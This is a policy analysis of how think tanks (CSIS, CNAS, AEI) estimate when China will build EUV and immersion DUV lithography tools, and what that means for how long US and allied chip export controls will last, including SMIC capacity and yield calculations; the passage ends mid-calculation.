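# How CSIS and CNAS use Chinese EUV timelines to judge how long chip export controls will last

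## Lithography tools, the controls on them and what durability means

Since 2019, and far more widely since 2022, the United States and its allies have restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China to slow its production of advanced chips for artificial intelligence and military computing. How long these export controls will keep working depends heavily on when Chinese firms will build good versions of one of these machines, the lithography tool.

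Researchers at two Washington think tanks have argued over that date for years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a large foreign-policy institute whose researchers disagree about the controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a smaller institute focused on defense and security policy. Three companies recur in their work. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced type. It sold 535 systems in 2025 and had revenue of €32.7 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's most advanced maker of logic chips, which compute rather than store data. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, designs AI chips that SMIC manufactures, and firms with ties to Huawei are trying to build Chinese lithography tools.

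### Why wavelength matters

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a silicon disk called a wafer. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that a lithography tool is essentially a projector. Light picks up the pattern of one layer from a mask, optics shrink the pattern and focus it on a light-sensitive coating, and the machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer and add material before the wafer returns for another layer.

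How fine a pattern one exposure can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how much light the optics collect and focus. The coefficient k1 covers the rest of the manufacturing process, and chipmakers work hard to push it down, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. With k1 at 0.3, a demanding value, the two kinds of tool that matter here compare as follows:

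- Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV): 0.3 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 43 nm
- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

"Immersion" refers to a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. An aperture above 1 is impossible without the water, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. The best DUV machines use it to reach 1.35. EUV machines collect much less light, but their wavelength is fourteen times shorter, which more than compensates. ASML's newest EUV model has an aperture of 0.55, which brings the resolution down to about 7 nm. Immersion tools cannot improve by a comparable amount, because even at the limit of k1 = 0.25, a single exposure cannot resolve features smaller than about 36 nm.

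The short wavelength also makes EUV hard to copy. Most materials, including lenses, absorb EUV light, so ASML uses mirrors in a vacuum, each with more than 100 layers and a surface smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. The light comes from falling droplets of tin. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, one laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one vaporizes it into a glowing plasma, and this happens 50,000 times a second.

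### How older tools make newer chips

The "7 nm" in a chip's description names a generation of manufacturing, called a node, not the distance between its wires. The tightest wiring repeats roughly every 40 nm at the 7 nm node and roughly every 30 nm at the 5 nm node. An immersion tool that prints 43 nm lines with 43 nm gaps makes a pattern that repeats every 86 nm, which is too coarse for either node.

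Multipatterning gets around this by printing one layer in several passes. The fab (the chip factory) prints every other line, etches them, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Two passes halve the spacing to 43 nm, and a slightly lower k1 reduces that to 40 nm. Three passes give about 29 nm. In another version, the fab coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two narrow ridges in its place. Repeating the process gives four.

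Extra passes take time and lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Each one occupies a scanner that could have been printing another wafer, requires more etching and coating, and has to line up with the last pass to within a few nanometers. In a hypothetical process with thirty extra steps that each spoil 1 percent of the chips, about a quarter of the output would be lost.

The method works at 7 nm. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion tools in 2018, and SMIC used the same kind of machine to make its 7 nm chip of 2023. The evidence is weaker for 5 nm. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, describes SMIC as attempting that node, apparently without a viable yield. Gregory Allen and Emily Benson argued in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls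 Deal* (2023) that making advanced chips solely with older equipment would be extremely difficult at a competitive quantity, quality and price. Meeting that standard matters less to a fab whose losses the state will cover than to a firm that must earn a profit.

### The controls, from 2019 to late 2026

The Dutch government closed off EUV first. Under American pressure it stopped granting licenses for sales to China in 2019, before ASML had shipped a single EUV machine there. (In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that one might nonetheless be operating in China. ASML denied it, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*.)

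The legal basis for controlling EUV tools already existed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control pact among more than forty states, covers lithography tools with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm or a resolution of 45 nm or finer. Immersion DUV tools meet neither criterion, because their wavelength is exactly 193 nm and their resolution is about 50 nm under the Wassenaar formula, which fixes k1 at 0.35. Allen and Benson of CSIS noted that the formula also does not account for multipatterning. Russia is a member and can veto any change, so governments that wanted to restrict immersion tools had to adopt controls beyond those in the pact.

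In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American firms need a license to ship to. The department said it would by default refuse licenses for equipment needed only to make chips at 10 nm or below, and would review applications for equipment also used at older nodes case by case.

The rules of October 7, 2022 went much further. They set a threshold of 16 nm for logic chips, with parallel thresholds for memory, and divided equipment into two groups. Tools useful only for chips beyond the threshold needed a license for any buyer in China, and Chinese-owned buyers could expect to be refused. General-purpose tools, which fabs use for both old and new chips, needed a license only if the receiving facility made advanced chips. Allen and Benson give the example of SMIC, whose 14 nm plants could buy neither group of tools, while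 its 28 nm plants could still buy the general-purpose ones.

American firms dominate several kinds of chipmaking equipment, but Dutch and Japanese firms dominate lithography. Allen and Benson estimated that China would probably need decades to replace what the United States had stopped selling if it worked alone, but might need as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The three governments reached an understanding on export controls in January 2023. Japan announced license requirements for 23 types of equipment that year, and from September the Dutch required a license to export ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models.

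In October 2023 Washington also restricted the middle of ASML's range, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, citing their American parts. The move prompted questions about sovereignty in the Dutch parliament, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) describes the restriction as covering only a limited number of advanced plants. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

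On December 2, 2024, the Commerce Department added 140 companies to the Entity List and widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods produced with American technology. The wider rule covers foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* points out that American-origin chips include those from any factory with American machines, which in effect means every chip in the world. Equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan was exempt because both countries had their own controls.

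For lithography, little has changed since. EUV remains blocked, the better immersion models need Dutch licenses, and Chinese fabs can still obtain the NXT:1980Di, which is capable of 7 nm work. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, extended its end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed companies. It suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. The newest American rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern chips, data centers and checks by contract chipmakers. The MATCH Act, which would press allies to match American equipment controls, was still a bill in late November, according to Quell's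 *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

### Country-wide and end-user controls

A country-wide control bars a type of tool from China, whoever the buyer is. EUV tools have in practice been under one since 2019. An end-user control allows the tool into China but tries to keep it out of certain factories. The term is used broadly here, to cover controls on named uses as well as named firms.

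End-user controls are hard to enforce because regulators have to know who runs a machine and what they make with it. The same immersion scanner can print 28 nm chips for cars or, with multipatterning, 7 nm chips for AI. American inspectors need permission from Chinese authorities to check in person. Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get older immersion tools that it could not buy under its own name, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Regulators don't need to know the user or the use under a country-wide control, because any shipment to that country is a violation.

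A ban on all immersion tools would cost more, though, and allies would bear most of the cost. ASML would lose ordinary Chinese chip factories as customers, along with the advanced ones, and Quell reports that the company expects China to account for around 20 percent of its sales in 2026. Allied law is also an obstacle. CSIS found that the European Union and its member states have no counterpart to the Entity List, and that allies generally cannot write a rule against one country as the United States can. The Dutch can require a license for a given model and decide on each application. They need not publish a change from case-by-case review to routine refusal, so outsiders can know which machines are restricted without knowing how strict the control is.

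### What it means for the controls to last

Durability is how long a control keeps limiting what China can make, allowing for workarounds and domestic substitutes. China could get around the lithography controls in three ways. Chinese firms could build EUV tools in volume. They could build immersion DUV tools in volume, which would free SMIC from needing imported lithography tools at 7 nm but wouldn't give it light of a shorter wavelength. Or Chinese fabs could accumulate enough imported DUV tools to make the chips they need through multipatterning alone. The controls last only until one of these routes, or a combination of them, produces enough chips.

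Rough arithmetic connects the three:

working chips per month = (tools × exposures per tool per month / exposures per wafer) × chips per wafer × yield

Multipatterning raises the number of exposures per wafer and lowers the yield. More tools can make up for both, at added cost, so any estimate of durability should include the size of the imported fleet as well as the date of a Chinese EUV machine. AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who reports thirty years in the field, cites an estimate of 350 immersion scanners now running in China but does not show the method behind it. Neither number translates directly into AI chip output, because the same scanners also print memory and older logic, and because a shortage of etching or measuring equipment can also limit a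 fab's production.

"Enough" is the least precise word in the definition. IAPS expects China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1 or 2 percent of what American companies produce. Supplying the Chinese military would take far fewer chips than matching Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, so two analysts can agree on every date and still disagree about whether the controls have stopped working.

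### Prototype, working chips, volume production

Dates for a Chinese EUV tool also differ because they refer to different milestones. The first is a prototype that produces EUV light or prints test patterns. The second is a machine that makes working chips, perhaps only a handful and at great expense. The third is volume production, the only milestone that counts when judging durability. At that stage the tool runs every day in a factory, reliably and cheaply enough to be worth using.

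ASML took more than a decade to get from demonstration EUV tools to commercial use. An industry consortium began commercial development of EUV in 1997, building on research from the 1980s, and ASML joined it in 1999. The company shipped demonstration tools from 2006 to 2008, its first full prototype, the NXE:3100, in 2010, and its first machine for high-volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC began using EUV commercially in 2019, for 7 nm chips, and TSMC's 5 nm production followed in 2020. AI Futures Project, the source of this chronology, notes that ASML's tools could have been called "pre-commercial" at any point from 2006 to 2019. A forecast that China will have a pre-commercial EUV machine by some year could therefore be right more than a decade before any factory relies on one.

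Much of that time went into making the machines commercially viable. ASML needed customers that would run real wafers through unfinished tools and help trace each defect to the scanner or to some other step. It also needed their money, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC all bought stakes in the company to keep the work going. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese rivals, never developed commercially viable EUV machines. IAPS estimates that ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years on research and development. The Chinese EUV machine that Reuters reported in December 2025 is a prototype that can produce some EUV light but is still far from making working chips.

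## How Gregory Allen of CSIS has estimated the delay, 2022 to 2025

Gregory Allen was directing CSIS's work on AI governance when the October 2022 rules came out. He had spent three years at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His papers rely heavily on interviews with unnamed executives and officials. In his main papers on the controls, he estimates how far behind Chinese firms are and what they can make in the meantime, but he doesn't name a year in which China will have a working EUV machine. Within a year, he had to revise his view of what Chinese firms could make.

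### The first estimates

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which Allen wrote for CSIS that October, dates SMIC's first mass production at 14 nm to 2022, eight years after Intel's in 2014. Allen also wrote that without American components, Chinese toolmakers would have to repeat what the American chip industry had achieved over seven decades.

The seven decades convey the size of the task and are not a forecast, since a follower who can see which designs worked does not need that long. The eight-year gap measures a lag that already existed, so it is not a forecast either, and Allen later shortened it. In CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from October 2023, he dated SMIC's commercial 14 nm production to 2019, which makes the gap five years. He also reported that SMIC had been selling 7 nm chips since July 2022 at the latest, about four years after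 TSMC. These were simple chips for mining cryptocurrency, but SMIC was already a generation further along than he had assumed.

The new rules in 2022 restricted AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking tools and the components of those tools. Allen's main claim about durability that year was that, of the four, toolmaking gave the United States by far its most durable advantage. He also expected the gap in chip performance to widen, because the Biden administration meant to leave its thresholds fixed while the rest of the world advanced.

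In May 2023, in CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, Allen wrote that the controls had set SMIC and other leading Chinese firms back by years, without saying how many. He wrote that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading lithography company, was building prototypes equivalent to machines ASML had produced in volume 15 years earlier. In a 2015 roadmap, the Chinese government had expected large-scale EUV production by 2023. Executives told Allen they doubted that Chinese firms could supply even 5 percent of the tool market at 28 nm within three years. He also quoted, without endorsing it, an estimate by ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, that copying ASML's technology would take "a decade or more."

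Allen had two reasons to expect slow progress. A fab needs a complete set of tools, so Chinese success in etching is of little use while other types of tool are missing. And toolmakers improve by learning how their machines perform in working fabs, but few fabs want a machine worse than the foreign one. Both reasons are weaker when a fab already owns a full set of foreign tools, because it can replace them one at a time. This fits Allen's own interviews, in which people in the equipment industry told CSIS that Chinese fabs often ran domestic and foreign machines side by side and passed on what they learned to the Chinese toolmakers.

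### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro smartphone on August 29, 2023. SMIC had made the phone's main processor on N+2, the second generation of its 7 nm process. The October 2022 rules were supposed to push Chinese logic production back to processes less advanced than 14 nm. Allen concluded in his October 2023 paper for CSIS that SMIC's best process had advanced instead.

SMIC had made the chip with immersion DUV tools and needed little other new equipment. Industry sources told Allen that a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its 14 nm equipment at more advanced nodes. SMIC's addition to the Entity List in December 2020 blocked little equipment except EUV tools, because almost no other equipment is useful only at 10 nm or below. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved licenses worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. By the time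 the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect in mid-2023, SMIC had most of the equipment it needed for 7 nm and mainly had to get better at using it.

Allen now set a higher limit on how advanced China's chips could become. He noted that no major international chipmaker had ever mass-produced 5 nm chips without EUV, and wrote that the controls appeared to keep China from going beyond 7 nm "in economically competitive terms" and beyond 5 nm altogether. This was a more modest claim than the one he had made in May, because the controls could now count as a partial success if they stopped SMIC from going much further, even if they didn't push it back.

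The evidence for the ceiling is weaker than it looks. Chipmakers that could buy EUV machines had little reason to persist with DUV at 5 nm, so the fact that none did is weak evidence that a firm with no alternative couldn't. Poor economics would not necessarily rule it out either. Allen calculated that $4.2 billion a year would pay for SMIC's entire planned 7 nm output, at 35,000 wafers a month and $10,000 a wafer, and China was then preparing a $40 billion state fund for the chip industry.

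### "Many years" and the ASML estimate

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that came close to the best American models of mid-2024. Allen responded in March with CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He wrote that without EUV, Huawei and SMIC would most likely remain at 7 nm, or perhaps a flawed 5 nm, "for many years." He supported this by quoting ASML's chief executive, who had said that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West.

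The ASML estimate could mean that Chinese chipmaking will trail the West by 10 to 15 years. Counting from the first commercial use of EUV in 2019, the natural starting point, China would reach that stage between 2029 and 2034. The estimate could also mean that China needs another 10 to 15 years from the time of Allen's report, which gives 2035 to 2040. "Many years" fits both readings, but they imply very different policies, because a government that expects the EUV barrier to fall in 2030 has much less time to use it than one that expects it to last until 2040.

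ASML knows better than anyone how long EUV took to develop, so its executives' guesses carry some weight. But it also has a commercial interest in the answer. A long lag makes its technology look hard to copy and supports the argument that governments can leave its remaining DUV sales alone, while a short lag supports the argument that bans push China to build its own machines. It is therefore hard to know whether the estimate is more likely to be too long or too short. The quotation doesn't explain how the estimate was made, and Dassen's "decade or more" isn't independent confirmation, because he also works for ASML. Allen also reported that Huawei was investing $1.66 billion in a research site in Shanghai and had hired people with experience at ASML and other foreign chip firms, which might shorten the lag.

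### The shortage that was not in lithography

Allen's most useful finding in the DeepSeek report is that SMIC was short of chipmaking equipment other than lithography scanners. Industry sources told CSIS in December 2024 that SMIC had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month at its two advanced Shanghai plants, one focused on 14 nm and the other on 7 nm and 5 nm. Yet it was making only about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. SMIC had bought the scanners before the Dutch restrictions began, but it lacked American equipment for etching, depositing thin films, and inspecting and measuring the wafer between steps. Without enough inspection and measuring tools, engineers struggle to find the source of defects, so the shortage held down yield as well as volume.

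Other Chinese fabs had the missing machines. According to Allen's sources, the companies SiEn and Pensun, along with a Huawei plant in Dongguan, had bought American tools that were under end-user controls. SiEn and Pensun told the suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, and denied any ties to Huawei. They had bought more tools than they could use, partly as a hedge against future controls. The sale to SMIC was negotiated at the end of 2024, and by early 2025 the machines were installed or waiting on site.

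With the machines transferred from SiEn and Pensun, SMIC could more than double its 7 nm capacity without any progress in lithography. It then aimed for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025, and the size of its building became the next limit. The transfers were a direct failure of end-user controls. Under a country-wide control on the same tools, SiEn and Pensun would have had nothing to pass on except tools they had bought before the control began.

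### What 50,000 wafers a month could produce

Allen worked out what that capacity would mean for AI. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two pieces of silicon, called dies, each of the type used in the older Ascend 910B. About 80 such dies fit on a wafer. His sources put the yield at 20 percent, and said that about 75 percent of finished 910Cs survived packaging, the step that joins the dies to their memory. If SMIC used all of its planned capacity for these chips, the monthly sum would be:

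50,000 wafers × 80 dies × 20% = 800,000 good dies

800,000 / 2 = 400,000 chips, of which 300,000 survive packaging

In February 2025, the *Financial Times* reported a yield of about 40 percent. Allen's sources disputed this, and he suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted chips that worked with degraded performance. The table shows how much the disagreement matters, along with the output possible at SMIC's earlier capacity.

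| Wafers per month | Yield | Good dies per month | 910Cs per month after packaging | 910Cs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 320,000 | 120,000 | 1.4 million |
| 50,000 | 20% | 800,000 | 300,000 | 3.6 million |
| 50,000 | 40% | 1,600,000 | 600,000 | 7.2 million |

Huawei's phone chips offer a rough check on the two Ascend yield figures, 20 and 40 percent. Defects spoil large dies more often than small ones, and the phone chips are about a sixth the size of an Ascend die. If defects fall at random, the phone chip's yield should be the sixth root of the Ascend's. An Ascend yield of 20 percent then implies 76 percent for phone chips, and 40 percent implies 86 percent. Both results are above the 50 to 70 percent range that Allen's sources gave for phone chips, but the 20 percent figure comes closer.

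Allen said SMIC was unlikely to use all its 7 nm capacity for Ascend chips, because Huawei also needs 7 nm chips for phones, laptops and telecommunications equipment, and SMIC has other customers. In a 2023 paper for CSIS, he cited a forecast of 60 million Huawei phones for 2024. At 550 chips per wafer and a yield of 50 percent, those phones would need about 18,000 wafers a month, nearly all of SMIC's 7 nm capacity at the start of 2025. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, was another possible limit. Huawei had stockpiled enough for about a year of its planned production.

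Actual output appears to have stayed far below the maximum of 3.6 million chips. The top of the IAPS forecast for 2026 is 2 percent of American output. For 3.6 million chips to be 2 percent, American companies would have to make the equivalent of 180 million Ascends a year, far more than they produce. The forecast doesn't show whether SMIC missed its capacity target, had poor yields or made other chips. But Allen had overestimated SMIC's expansion before. In October 2023 he expected it to reach 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm soon, and more than a year later it was at 20,000.

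Sales of Ascend chips would be a poor measure of SMIC's output in any case. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC. At the same packaging yield, those dies alone would be enough for about 750,000 Ascend 910C chips.

### A long lag in tools, a short lead in AI

In the same report Allen wrote that it was unrealistic to expect an American lead in AI of more than "a year or two," even with extremely aggressive controls. The lead in AI can be much shorter than the many-year lag in chipmaking tools because a company can train a good AI model on chips from an older node if it has enough of them and uses them well.

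Smaller process nodes also account for only a small part of the gains in AI performance. In his 2023 paper, Allen cited Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, who said that AI training on Nvidia chips had become 1,000 times faster in ten years. The move from 28 nm to 5 nm accounted for a factor of only 2.5. Much of the rest came from better chip design, which Huawei can pursue at 7 nm. DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia chips that were legal to sell to China at the time, and Chinese firms also had access to smuggled chips. Better training methods spread quickly because companies publish them or employees talk.

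Growth rates that Allen took from Epoch AI, a research institute, help to connect the two timescales. Epoch estimated that the computing power available for AI was growing 4.6-fold a year and that algorithms were improving threefold, for a combined rate of 13.8-fold. At that pace, a Chinese lab with equally good algorithms would be about 10 or 11 months behind if it had a tenth of an American lab's computing power, and about 21 months behind if it had a hundredth. This rough illustration assumes that computing power grows equally fast in both countries. If SMIC cannot keep up, the American lead will lengthen. Allen expected the controls to have their greatest effect later, as American companies increased their computing power by further factors of ten.

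Allen concluded that controls could slow China's efforts but not stop them, and that the United States should use the time to reach human-level AI first and then build longer-lasting advantages. Meanwhile, it had to prevent large-scale chip smuggling and keep Huawei and SMIC from becoming a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. He wanted more money, staff and intelligence support for BIS, which had fewer than 600 employees to oversee all American exports with both civilian and military uses. He also wanted less warning before new rules. The plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked in August 2024, but the restrictions took effect only in December, which gave Huawei four months to stock up. He considered strict rules with large loopholes the worst choice because they brought nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy without the benefits.

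This strategy depends on human-level AI arriving while the lead lasts, and on the first country to build it gaining an advantage that others cannot soon copy. If either assumption is wrong, a lead of a year or two is worth much less. The EUV date would then matter more, because the contest would go on long enough for China to get past 7 nm.

### The 2025 testimony and SMIC's progress since

In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) stated that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nm for years and might remain there for years more. He thought that Chinese chipmakers might have been at or near parity with the world's leaders if the first Trump administration had not blocked EUV, and he considered the controls on advanced chipmaking tools the most important American controls. He argued that no American policy would persuade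 China to give up on self-sufficiency, so the aim should be to make self-sufficiency as expensive and complicated as possible. Such a policy can be worthwhile even if it never stops China, so the case for it depends less on any particular EUV date.

Reuters reported on the Chinese EUV prototype later that month. The CSIS podcast episode *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* covers the prototype. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on technology policy at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024 and supports keeping the controls. The episode description attributes the assessment of the prototype to McGuire, so it is not evidence that Allen changed his own estimate. CSIS now lists Allen as a former senior adviser.

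Evidence bearing on Allen's description of SMIC appeared within days of his testimony, when TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new SMIC process, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, classed N+3 as an improved 7 nm process. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reported that N+3 was still clearly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

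STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, published a more detailed teardown in June 2026. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* compared the Kirin 9030 with a chip made on N6, TSMC's mature 7 nm-class process, which uses EUV. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, against 108 million for N6, and the measurements imply that N+3 is about 22 percent denser than N+2. To reach this density, SMIC had to use quadruple patterning on its tightest wiring layer, where TSMC needs only double patterning. The researchers estimate that a further SMIC process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm without EUV, though it would probably take longer to develop and cost more than N+3.

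The label "stuck at 7 nm" is therefore still accurate in late 2026, but it hides considerable improvement within the node and doesn't reflect production volume. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong succeeds, estimates based on SMIC's plants alone will understate China's capacity.

Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, does not show whether SMIC has moved beyond 7 nm. The chip stacks layers of logic on top of one another, according to Bùi in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Stacking can fit more transistors into the same area without finer patterning, so a phone could get faster without a 5 nm process. Huawei also says that the chip contains no American-made components, according to Amir (2026) in *Huawei says its new smartphone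 chip is entirely free of any US-made components*, but American machines could still have helped to make those components.

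## Why CNAS worries more about older DUV tools than about EUV

Reuters published the first account of the Chinese EUV prototype on December 17, 2025, two weeks after Allen's Senate testimony. CNAS responded two days later with a commentary that treats the prototype as a distant problem. It sees a more immediate threat in the immersion DUV tools that Chinese fabs already own and the ones ASML can still sell them.

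### The Shenzhen prototype

In *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, Reuters reporter Fanny Potkin described a machine in Shenzhen that fills nearly an entire factory floor. Former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025 after reverse-engineering the company's EUV tools. Two people with knowledge of the project said it generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

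The Chinese EUV prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the researchers have struggled to get systems as precise as those the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML. The project also relies on foreign parts. Some came from older ASML machines or secondhand markets, and others are export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. So the prototype doesn't show that Chinese suppliers could build another without foreign parts.

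The Chinese government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028. People close to the project told Potkin that 2030 was more realistic. The article gives no date for volume production.

CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) applies the 2030 date to a later milestone, saying the prototype "reportedly won't reach commercial viability until 2030 at the earliest." Michelle Nie and Janet Egan of CNAS wrote the paper with Autumn Dorsey of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They also warned that Beijing has a record of overstating its breakthroughs in chipmaking equipment. That warning hardly applies here, because Beijing had announced nothing and Potkin's account came from anonymous insiders in a secret project.

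Changing the milestone makes EUV look closer than the Reuters report implies. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and did not get to commercial chips until 2019. It shipped a pre-production machine, the NXE:3100, in 2010, which was still nine years before commercial use. If Chinese engineers needed half of those nine years after making their first working chips in 2030, factories would start to rely on the machine around 2034 or 2035. The engineers might be faster, since they can study EUV machines that already work, or slower, since they lack ASML's suppliers.

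The later EUV date partly helps CNAS's case, because China would depend on DUV for longer, but allied firms would also have to give up sales for longer. A ban on DUV sales would also be much less effective once China could make enough good immersion tools, which could happen well before it has EUV. In July 2026, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* cited a source who said that mass production had begun. The date when China has a good DUV tool therefore matters more for CNAS's proposal than the EUV date, and the commentary doesn't estimate it.

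### The argument for restricting DUV

CNAS argues that Chinese EUV is years away, but that multipatterning with immersion DUV tools already works and China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. CNAS acknowledges that multipatterning lowers yields, takes longer, costs more and still can't produce chips that match the best foreign ones. Weaker chips also need more electricity for the same work, but CNAS considers this a small obstacle for China, which is building new energy sources ten times faster than the United States.

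The controls on immersion tools therefore matter most in the next few years, and CNAS finds them too loose because older models are subject only to end-user controls. If China scales up production with these tools, CNAS expects that Washington would lose its strongest means of holding back Chinese AI, Chinese labs would get the computing power they are short of, and Chinese firms could sell cheap AI chips abroad that compete with American ones.

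A later date for commercial EUV strengthens the first step, and SMIC's 7 nm chips support the second. The third is harder to judge because it depends on how many chips China needs, which the commentary doesn't specify.

### Where the sales figures come from

CNAS reports that ASML sold 70 percent of its immersion DUV systems to Chinese buyers in 2024, and that Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment that year from the five leading allied suppliers, 66 percent more than in 2022. Both numbers match a 2025 report from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee got its data from the five companies: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research.

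China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in the 2022 fiscal year to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. China accounted for only 36 percent of the company's total revenue in 2024, because EUV machines cost far more and none of them went to China. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i, the model that most Chinese firms could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero. Fabs were evidently buying the machines they could still get in case they lost access to those too. China's share of ASML's revenue then fell to 24 percent in the first quarter of 2025.

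The $38 billion figure is less informative about lithography because it includes services as well as products and covers every kind of chipmaking tool. Much of that equipment went to plants that make memory or older logic chips.

CNAS cites one unnamed expert for its claim that ASML's tools need servicing by the company about every six months. A 2026 American Enterprise Institute report repeats that interval and gives a 70 percent figure, but it cites CNAS for both, so it adds no independent support for either.

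### What CNAS recommends

CNAS wants Washington to first persuade its allies to join it in ending sales of immersion tools to all of China and stopping allied companies from maintaining the tools already there. These allies are the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, which supplies the optics for lithography tools, and South Korea, which makes high-bandwidth memory. CNAS bases its case for ending maintenance on existing US law, because advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired some equipment in violation of US controls and have made chips for restricted companies such as Huawei.

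If the allies refuse, the United States could use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to block the sales itself. CNAS calls this an extreme measure, useful partly as a threat in negotiations. The United States would first have to withdraw the exemption it granted the Netherlands and Japan.

In its commentary, CNAS acknowledges that ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nikon would lose sales, that American chip and AI companies would gain from weaker Chinese competition, and that China would retaliate. It calls the costs to allied firms modest beside the consequences of Chinese superiority in AI, but quantifies neither. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the ASML sales at risk from a bill with similar aims at up to $9 billion. Some of that loss might be temporary. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that if China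 were shut out, chipmakers would build the fabs elsewhere, with perhaps "a temporary hiccup." But Wennink was talking about demand for new machines, and the income from servicing machines already in China would not move with the new fabs.

### How many AI chips the imported tools could make

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, tried to measure the fleet in *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres. ASML shipped 129 immersion systems worldwide in 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese firms bought 70 percent of them, or about 90. They calculate that each machine could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year, running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour. They conclude that the 90 machines alone could support several million 7 nm-class wafers.

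They also write that China's fleet of several hundred immersion tools will "almost certainly" be able to print 1.6 million AI dies in 2026. That is Huawei's production target, and the fleet could print far more. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so with the packaging losses that Allen reported, 1.6 million working dies would make about 600,000 finished chips.

By a rough calculation, this would take only a small part of the fleet. Suppose each wafer needs 100 exposures, all on immersion tools, and each scanner makes 1.2 million exposures a year, half of AEI's theoretical limit. AEI estimates that a 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, some of which need extra passes, so 100 is a reasonable round number. With Allen's figures of 80 dies per wafer and a 20 percent yield, each wafer gives 16 working dies.

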